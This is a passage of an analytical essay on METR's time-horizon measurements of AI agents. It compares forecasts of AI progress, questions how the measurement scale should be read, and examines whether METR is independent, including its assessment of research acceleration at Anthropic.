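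Zhao also tested directly whether a long task behaves like a short one with more added at the end. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. Longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make decisions in business systems, likewise found that the risk of failure grew as the work went on. Zhao's task was artificial and neither study used METR's tasks, so they don't refute Ord's later view. But they make it risky for an employer to predict how an agent will handle the start of a long job from its record on short ones.

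### What each camp can claim

Fast-automation forecasters can point out that OpenAI's data describe AI research, the work their argument depends on, and that unaided success there doubled in seven months. They can also treat the gap as a delay. At 3.6 months per doubling, an 18-fold gap would take 15 months to close and a 33-fold gap 18 months. The more careful forecasters had already allowed for a gap, as Eli Lifland did by requiring a ten-year horizon on METR's scale for what amounts to six months of real work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is already greatly speeding up research there. If so, agents can matter without passing any particular reliability threshold. But these forecasters can't claim that METR's working-week horizon describes what agents reliably do in an office.

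"AI as Normal Technology" is more convincing about present abilities. AI companies are about the easiest place for agents to succeed, because they have expert users, huge budgets and plenty of checkable work, yet agents there failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted without help. Agents will probably do worse in hospitals and law firms. The flat 80% horizon also looks like the capability-reliability gap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But their forecast that change will take decades depends on the gap persisting or growing, and seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish that. The rise from 13% to 35% on the longer tasks is some evidence against expecting messy work to hold agents back for long.

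Measurement critics can claim that an hour on METR's chart and an hour in OpenAI's records are different units, and that most arguments over the gap have ignored this. But by their own standards, they can't replace the chart with company data. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, an AI system judged the outcomes in the method OpenAI has described, the tasks are secret, and the company chose what to publish. METR's original chart is less open to criticism on each of these points.

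## How one record supports different forecasts

Two people can accept every point on METR's chart and agree on how far the results carry over to real work, but still differ by years over when AI will reach a given horizon. To forecast a date, they must choose which part of the past trend to extend and what shape of curve to draw, and several choices fit the existing points about equally well. The shape of the curve is therefore the second crux of the dispute, and studying today's models more closely would do little to resolve it.

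### Three growth rates and their dates

METR's last measurement with TH1.1 gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert reports a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is a rough starting point, but it is good enough for comparing growth rates.

The number of doublings from there to a longer horizon is

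log₂(target / 16)

A work-month of 167 hours is 3.38 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.97. Multiplying each figure by the doubling time gives the time until that horizon is reached. The dates in the table add that time to May 2026, when METR published the measurement.

| Doubling time | Source | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | METR's original seven months | 717 days (spring 2028) | 1,477 days (spring 2030) |
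| 131 days | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 443 days (summer 2027) | 913 days (late 2028) |
| 110 days | TH2 | 372 days (spring 2027) | 766 days (mid-2028) |

The slowest and fastest rates give dates almost a year apart for the work-month and almost two years apart for the work-year. A mistake about the starting point matters less for more distant targets. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every date comes forward by one doubling time, whether the target is a month or a decade of work.

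The middle row is itself uncertain, because METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for that doubling time. That range puts a work-year horizon anywhere from 745 to 1,122 days away.

A few months of new data hardly help to choose between the rates. After half a year, the three rates would give horizons of 29, 42 and 51 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra in November, which is compatible with all three because a single measurement this high on the scale can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

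### How long an acceleration can stay hidden

The table above assumes steady doubling. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 118 days and the third 106. The first n doublings then take

131 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days

The next table compares this curve with steady 131-day doublings, again starting from 16 hours.

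| Time since the start | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 110 hours | 137 hours | 1.24 |
| 18 months | 290 hours | 563 hours | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 760 hours | 3,400 hours | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 5,250 hours | 2.3 million hours | 440 |

After one year, the two curves differ by less than two measurements of the same model might. After two years, one curve predicts tasks of four or five work-months, while the accelerating curve predicts tasks of 20 work-months. After three years, the accelerating curve has passed a thousand working years, and nobody can say what a horizon that long would mean.

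How much one new measurement should change a forecaster's mind depends on its error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) in the logarithm of the horizon, a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

σ = ln(66 / 5.3) / 3.92 = 0.64

or a factor of about 1.9. When two curves differ by a ratio r, one measurement multiplies the odds in favour of the true curve by an average of

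e^((ln r)² / 2σ²)

where the average is over the logarithm of the odds. After one year, r is 1.24 and the multiplier is 1.06. Someone who started out thinking the two curves equally likely would move to about 51% for the true one. After 18 months the multiplier is 1.7. After two years it is 15, and the same person would be at 94%.

Those are averages. A single measurement would fall closer to the wrong curve 43% of the time after one year and 12% of the time after two. So two people who haven't changed their minds after following the chart for a year aren't necessarily being stubborn.

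The calculation assumes normal errors in the logarithm, a single measurement and no bias shared between measurements. More measurements would help if their errors were independent, but it would take 47 after one year to match a single measurement after two. METR tests every model on the same tasks, so the errors in its measurements are not independent. A smaller error would help much more. Using the interval for Claude Mythos Preview instead of the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would make the multipliers 1.1 after one year and about 140 after two.

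Shared bias in the task lengths could make the evidence favour the wrong forecast. Suppose METR had overstated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of 2.3, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, but not the lengths behind the 16-hour starting point. After two years of steady doubling, METR would on average measure about 1,750 hours instead of 760, which is slightly closer to the accelerating curve than to the steady one. The evidence would then favour the accelerating curve by about 1.4 to one.

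The figure of 15 also depends on comparing only two curves. A steady doubling time of 110 days, which nobody can rule out, would produce 1,590 hours after two years. One measurement would separate that from the accelerating curve by a factor of only about two, so it is much easier to learn that progress has been fast than that it is speeding up.

### Reasons to expect steady, slower or faster doublings

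The data fit more than one curve, so forecasters rely on arguments about what drives the growth. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. It had already doubled many times and a simple exponential still fitted well, so he saw little reason to prefer a more complicated curve.

Greenblatt thought that growth would eventually speed up, for the reason *AI 2027* gives, that very long tasks need few skills beyond those for fairly long ones. Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about when this would happen. Greenblatt thought that people have the full set of skills once they can handle projects of a few months, that the skills for a day or a week of work are not enough, and that AI would reach that point later than people do. Greenblatt therefore gave a 10% to 15% chance that doublings would average twice the expected speed before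 the 80% horizon reached a month, while Kokotajlo gave about 35%. Both had seen the same chart, and its data could not show which estimate was better.

#### Limits on practice and chips

One reason to expect a slowdown is that more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model may bring smaller and smaller gains. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggested that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text). He also noted that the fast growth of 2025 could have been a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to the older rate.

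The supply of chips could also slow the trend without stopping it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the horizon rises as a fixed power of the compute used for practice, and that this compute has grown tenfold a year while the horizon doubled every 131 days. Once practice takes up nearly all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If the total grows fivefold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises to 187 days. If the total can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the doubling time rises to 253 days. The horizon would then take nearly five years to grow from 16 hours to a work-year, instead of two and a half.

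Better training methods get more from each chip, so they could make up some of the difference. Even if the faster pace is temporary, two years of doubling every three and a half months leave the horizon 11 times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. Someone who expects the old rate to return should therefore still move every later forecast date two years earlier.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. TH2's doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than the 170 days (about 5.6 months) Greenblatt expected. This is evidence against the view that a limit was about to slow progress in 2025, but it is little evidence about whether chip supply will slow it in 2028.

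#### Splitting up long projects

Cotra suggests that horizons may grow faster once they reach several weeks, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, since each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game that takes a day to build is a little easier to divide. A month-long project often goes better if somebody writes a plan and hands out the pieces, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller ones.

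If all long work were like this, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down, and splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and could keep far more detailed records than a human team would tolerate.

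By the same argument, the curve could accelerate without models improving any faster, if long tasks are not much harder than medium ones. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. A project that takes one person a year but a team five weeks would then count as a five-week task, and the curve would climb more slowly.

#### AI speeding up its own development

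Growth would also speed up if AI systems made AI research faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic this way. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. METR estimated that progress had been twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, and reasons that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

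METR's report that it saw no bottleneck is weaker evidence than it sounds. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. TH2, published two weeks later, showed the frontier horizon still doubling at a steady rate. Both results can be right, since the first concerns a single company and relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Still, the horizon trend does not yet show the acceleration that some people expect from faster research.

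Tadepalli shows how finely balanced the matter could be. In this model, ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easiest improvements first, such as removing duplicated text from training data. AI that helps with research pushes the other way. In the long run, doubling the total amount of research done multiplies the growth rate by

2^(r − 1)

where r is the smaller of the two rates of return, which in 80% of the simulations was the return on efficiency. At Tadepalli's central estimate for that return, 1.07, the growth rate rises by 5%, which on a chart would be almost impossible to tell from steady growth. At the lower end of the interval, 0.45, it falls by about a third. At the upper end, 2.52, it nearly triples, provided that the share of tasks AI can do keeps up.

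In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration sustains itself, and learning everything else would remove 24%. If the model is right, even a perfect time-horizon chart would not be enough to determine how the trend will continue. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, either of which could slow progress further.

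### Criticism of the curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a prominent target for critics of accelerating forecasts because it includes a curve that people could check. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter replied that the scenario's accelerating line reached about four hours by the end of that year. Reaching four hours would have required more than three doublings in under five months, or one every six weeks. Another commenter added that the leading SWE-bench score was about 75%, while the scenario's figure for the end of the month was 85%.

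The sceptical commenters were right to doubt the line, which had the 80% horizon reaching four hours in December 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

Critics can say that the published curve was much too steep, but the data have not ruled out acceleration. If doublings accelerate, the middle settings of the simpler *AI 2027* model give task horizons of 71 minutes at the end of 2025 and about 95 minutes in February 2026. If doublings stay steady, they give 65 and 82 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came in slightly below both February figures, and given the margins of error, it fits one about as well as the other.

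Naam objects more broadly that forecasts like this one predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. METR's 80% horizons have mostly been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, but Claude Opus 4.6's was about ten times shorter. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is therefore probably between four and ten hours. The 80% horizon would have to double about every 50 days, more than twice as fast as it does now, to reach even one work-year by the end of 2027.

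Naam's comparison with real work gives less reason to doubt the curve's shape. If the gap stayed constant, even at OpenAI's 111-fold, it would delay the trend by less than seven doubling times, and the evidence that the gap is widening covers only four months at one company.

*AI 2027* therefore has a mixed record. Task horizons are shorter than predicted by the curve that made it famous, but research speed, which the curve was supposed to predict, is several months ahead of the forecast by METR's estimate for Anthropic. Either AI can speed up research with shorter horizons than the forecasters thought, which would make the curve less important to their argument, or one of the two measurements is misleading.

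### Whether "exponential" describes AI or the axis

Every curve so far is in hours, and Lewis objects that an added hour or a doubling does not always represent the same gain in capability. People can say that one model is better than another but not how much better, just as a football fan can rank a star above an average professional but cannot say that the star is three times as good.

METR's data can make AI progress look explosive or steady, depending on what is plotted. The task horizon, plotted in hours, curves steeply upwards. The share of METR's tasks that each model solves rises in close to a straight line until 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterwards. The two charts contain nearly the same information, because each additional six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

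Treating hours as units of capability leads to odd results. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute difference would make one version update a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. At 80% reliability, the update would still be 40% as large as all earlier progress.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take as tasks get harder. A task slightly beyond someone's ability takes a bit longer, and one far beyond it can take hundreds of times as long. An adult answers 7 × 8 at once, while a child who hasn't learned the tables has to work it out. That adult might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an afternoon. Psychologists who time people on tests find much the same pattern. If time rises exponentially with difficulty, then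 a model that improves in equal steps, like a child going through school, will show an exponentially growing horizon.

The best reply is that a forecast about a threshold doesn't need equal units. Relabelling the axis doesn't change whether an agent can do half of all month-long tasks by a certain date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the growth over time is an empirical finding, because METR's statistical model doesn't use release dates, and they don't dispute it in their reanalysis. Defenders of the chart also don't have to claim that an agent with twice the horizon is twice as good. Its user has to step in half as often but has twice as much unfamiliar work to understand each time, so the gain in speed may be small.

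This reply supports the dates at which models passed earlier thresholds. It gives less support to forecasts of future dates, because a trend that is straight on one axis can bend on another. For example, difficulty as Nguyen and Fithian measure it hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If a model improved at a constant rate on their measure, its time horizon would rise quickly through that range and then more slowly. If difficulty rises slowly again beyond 30 hours, as Cotra's argument about splitting up projects implies, steady improvement will look like acceleration. Lewis is therefore right that an upward bend on the chart would not by itself prove that AI progress had sped up.

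#### The speed-up of 2024

Lewis applies the same reasoning to the faster growth since 2024. METR's scale joins the very short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST ones. An HCAST task resembles a chain of short steps, so a small difference in how well two models do each step becomes a large difference in how often they finish the task. If models improved at a constant rate, their progress would therefore appear to speed up as they moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the line on METR's chart turns upwards at that point.

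The Epoch Capabilities Index starts rising faster at about the same time, which until now has been the best reason to believe in the speed-up. Lewis thinks the index could have the same fault. Tests released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived that year. WeirdML, a single test that doesn't combine older and newer ones, shows no acceleration.

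If Lewis is right, two measurements that seem to confirm each other share the same error. But Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce the same patterns, and one test without a bend is weak evidence against several that show one. Lewis's suspicion is a good reason to put less trust in the agreement between the two series, but not to conclude that there was no acceleration in 2024.

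Whether the change of rate was real matters less for forecasting than it first seems to. Models moved past the shorter tasks years ago, so every new measurement comes from the longer ones. A forecast of the next horizon should extend the faster rate either way. Neither chart shows whether AI research itself sped up in 2024.

### How dated forecasts have turned out

Several people published forecasts precise enough to compare with METR's November measurement of about 40 hours. The table gives the 50% horizon each forecaster expected for the end of 2026.

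| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | About 17 hours |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | A little over 20 hours |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra | March 2026 | Over 100 hours |

Greenblatt's figure follows from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a doubling time of 170 days. Greenblatt also expected a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. That is one doubling from 40 hours, so a two-week horizon should arrive between spring and summer of 2027 at any of METR's rates.

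Part of this miss comes from a change in how the horizon was measured. TH1.1 raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, and applying the same growth to that figure gives 27 hours at the end of 2026. That cuts the error from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5 without any change in Greenblatt's view of how fast AI was improving.

About a dozen METR staff answered a rough poll when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the figure would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. Reaching 20 hours would have taken nearly three doublings in little more than a year, so they expected faster growth than the seven-month trend, and actual growth was faster still. They also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable number to report, because it was running out of long tasks. METR built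 a new set of tasks to produce the 40-hour figure, so that figure isn't quite what the staff were forecasting.

Cotra's January forecast put the middle 60% of outcomes between 15 and 40 hours, and the measurement was at the top of that range. The range left almost no room for error about progress itself. Even if Cotra had known the best model's true horizon exactly, measurements with the same error as Claude Opus 4.6's would have varied about that much.

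In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the task horizon of AI models would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also based the guess on other results. Of the 19 software tasks in the set estimated to take more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check the guess.

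No published horizon had come near 100 hours by early December. Cotra's growth rate was reasonable, since going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year takes a doubling about every 107 days, almost exactly what TH2 found. But the starting point was probably too high. Alexander Barry's correction for random error in the human times put Claude Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, and the same growth rate from there gives 64 hours. Cotra was too cautious in January and seems to have relied too much on one high measurement in March.

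The three forecasts that came out too low were not independent errors, because the forecasters knew one another's work and relied on the same chart. They had all given some weight to the slow growth before 2023. Simply extrapolating a past growth rate would have done better or worse depending on the period used. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. A year of growth from there gives 19 hours at METR's rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023, and 91 hours at the rate since 2024. The measured value was 40 hours. If that measurement is as uncertain as Claude Opus 4.6's was, it does not rule out any of the three growth rates.

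## What makes a measurement acceptable to opponents

People on every side of the AI risk debate still use METR's chart, although it has not settled how fast AI will advance. Historians and philosophers of science have studied how other measurements gained similar acceptance while related theories were still in dispute.

### How rivals come to share a number

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, described one way opponents can come to accept the same measurement in *Image and Logic* (1997). In the early 1900s Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had incompatible theories of the electron and meant different things by its mass. Physicists on all sides still agreed on how to test the theories. Walter Kaufmann and later Alfred Bucherer sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields and measured how far their paths bent. Kaufmann's results counted against Lorentz and Einstein,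 but Bucherer's supported them. Galison calls such an area of limited agreement a trading zone, because traders from two cultures can agree on the terms of an exchange while valuing the goods for different reasons.

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that experts replace their own judgment with calculation by fixed rules when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, had to show that each project's benefits exceeded its costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its figures, and the government's engineers and economists responded by making the rules stricter and more uniform. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, could rely more on discretion. Public rules let outsiders check a calculation without knowing or liking the person who did it.

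Neither account explains how anyone can tell that a new scale is right. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines this problem: checking a thermometer requires knowing the true temperature, which only a thermometer can measure. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities, so he preferred air. Chang adds that the first instruments had to roughly match people's sense of hot and cold before anyone would use them to correct it.

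Regnault's test can also be applied to time horizons, where it requires two sets of tasks to give the same model the same horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on TH1 and TH1.1 differ by about a tenth, but those of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 differ by a factor of 2.4. The two sets share 155 tasks, some of them revised, so wholly separate sets might agree less well. By this standard, the scale is good enough to show that models' horizons have grown from minutes to hours, but not to give a precise horizon for any one model.

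### Seven conditions

None of these authors offers a checklist, but their accounts suggest seven conditions that would help opponents accept the same measurement.

| Condition | Reason for it | The time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A unit everyone understands | Chang: a new scale has to start from a standard people already use | Passes, though many readers mistake a newcomer's hours for a colleague's |
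| A procedure that presupposes neither side's theory | Galison: rivals can agree on a method without agreeing on what it means | Passes on scoring, less clearly on the choice of tasks |
| Open data and code | Porter: strangers need to check the calculation | Passes for scores and code, fails for most of the tasks |
| Limitations stated by the producer | Chang: a scale improves through correction | Passes |
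| Reanalysis by outsiders | Porter: hostile checking makes rules stricter | Passes |
| Results that could embarrass either side | Galison: the electron experiments put every theory at risk | Passes for one side only |
| A producer not seen as a party to the dispute | Porter: distrust of the producer creates the demand for rules | Fails |

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that companies can't train their models on them. As a result, outsiders can't judge whether the instructions were clear or the scoring was fair. Publishing every task would satisfy the strangers Porter describes, but it would spoil the test for the next model.

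METR discloses weaknesses in its own measurements. It says on its results page that its human completion times probably overstate how long an expert would take, and it keeps a dated list of corrections, including one that lowered its measure of recent growth. The outside reanalyses changed some horizons considerably but not the overall trend.

The choice of tasks is less neutral than the scoring. Because METR studies loss of control, it measures the skills an AI system would need to build its successor, and TH2 focuses on those skills even more. Someone who thinks the pace of change depends on hospitals, courts and building sites would have chosen other tasks, and would probably have found a much shorter time horizon.

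The comparison with Kaufmann's electrons fails on the condition about embarrassment. A plateau in 2025 would have badly weakened the fast-automation forecasters' case. METR also published the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down by 19%, a result that a group intent on raising the alarm might have preferred to withhold. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect test scores to keep rising, so no horizon, however long, contradicts their view, and they concede little by accepting the chart.

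### METR's ties

METR openly states its views about AI risk. In describing its mission, it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Its technical staff now include Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, two of the forecasters whose predictions its chart tests. Its donors range from the Pew Charitable Trusts to funds known for supporting work on catastrophic risks, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

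*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people have criticized METR staff for being too close to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members fear an AI catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judging their models.

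Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same rule would often require METR to do so. Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens (the units of text by which the companies sell model access), which can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges has a weaker suspicion about a ten-million-dollar grant that came through the RAND Corporation from a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

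METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its head, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the evaluator generally charges the companies it works for a market rate, never makes payment depend on the outcome, and recuses anyone with a financial interest. Charging fees avoids relying on gifts, but it means the company being evaluated is also a customer.

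Both suspicions about METR give it a motive to overstate the time horizon, since a campaigner who wanted people to worry about AI would like long horizons, and so would a company with a model to sell. That is a fair reason to check METR's figures, and people who checked them found errors in both directions and no sign that METR had steered the result. The Army Corps of Engineers openly favoured building dams, but its opponents could still dispute its arithmetic. METR's critics can do the same with its chart because the scores and code are open, so METR's failure on the last condition does limited damage there. The failure matters far more when METR publishes a judgment that nobody else can check.

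### The assessment of Anthropic

METR published such a judgment on 5 November 2026, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

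The main estimate is that the pace has doubled since October 2025, but it covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The public evidence for it comes largely from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and a steeper one to those after it, then compared the slopes. The result depends on which models the fit includes and how it treats test difficulty. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with other lines, including some that allow for a one-off jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived.

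| Analysis | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the faster pace starting ten weeks after that | 1.69 |

If the factor is 1.1, Anthropic now makes about 13 months of progress at the old pace each year, and if it is 2.9, almost three years of progress. Brinsa reports that METR found most of its alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

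METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up adds a second uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI is adding 80% of the old pace. METR would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 times or three times the old one, and AI would then be adding 24% or 160% of the old pace. At 24%, AI would be a useful tool, while at 160% it would contribute more to the company's progress than everything the company had before.

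#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

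At least one redaction bears directly on the conclusion. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher in the report whose favoured interpretation was a "[redacted non-AI factor]", which readers can't weigh without knowing what it is. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

One member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses the case to attack the standard that METR followed, a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators. Under the checklist, evaluators report only whether their staff work for the company at the same time, so the correct answer was "No", but the scientific journal *PNAS*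 counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, although METR disclosed the job talks anyway. A larger worry, which METR itself noted, is that criticising a company's redactions could make companies less willing to give it access again.

METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that Anthropic's own case did not support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's team also had not predicted the November result. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

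#### How readers reacted

Readers disagreed about how far to trust evidence they could not see, but few accused METR of getting the answer wrong. Mowshowitz, who already expected fast progress, changed that view only slightly and took METR to be implying that the unpublished case was stronger than the published one. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) went through the limitations and still found the central result significant. Naam, who thinks forecasts based on the chart are badly wrong, called METR's people honest and competent but Anthropic "irresponsible" for holding back the most compelling evidence. dprkay accepted that the pace may now have doubled, but thought the increase had been closer to 1.5 times for much of the year.

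Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

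Byrne's request suggests a way to satisfy some of the conditions without publishing trade secrets. The parliamentary committee has no stake in Anthropic's success and some reason to look for faults, but it may not have the expertise to tell a jump from a change of slope. An invited sceptic of fast progress, with METR's level of access and the right to publish a dissent, would therefore be even better. Currently, the assessment depends on METR's reputation, which comes partly from the chart, and people trust the chart because they can check it.

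### Companies that grade themselves

Without an outside evaluator, a company controls both the definition of success and the evidence for it. In autumn 2025 Sam Altman promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced that it had one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the same company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. Much of the evidence was about spending and volume, which OpenAI called easy to measure but sometimes hard to interpret. The announcement may be accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI could have shown that the company had missed its target, so a sceptic learns little from the announcement. OpenAI's next goal is a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves time to agree on a definition and an outside evaluator.

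Another difficulty is that outsiders can't tell in which direction a company would want to bias its figures. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were unaudited and came days after Anthropic had filed to go public, when a reputation for fast progress was worth money.

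In August, by contrast, Anthropic had an incentive to report a smaller speedup, because it treats a doubling of its pace of progress as a threshold. It told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

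The central estimate of 1.97 is less than 2% below 2, but METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the measurement is too imprecise to show whether the company was above or below 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. Staff impressions don't settle the question either. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

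Outside assessors are becoming more common. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) argues that this falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Bak-Coleman pointed out that another of the four, Goodfire, took an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds one, but would not disqualify Goodfire for that alone.

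### Whether people agree only because the number is vague

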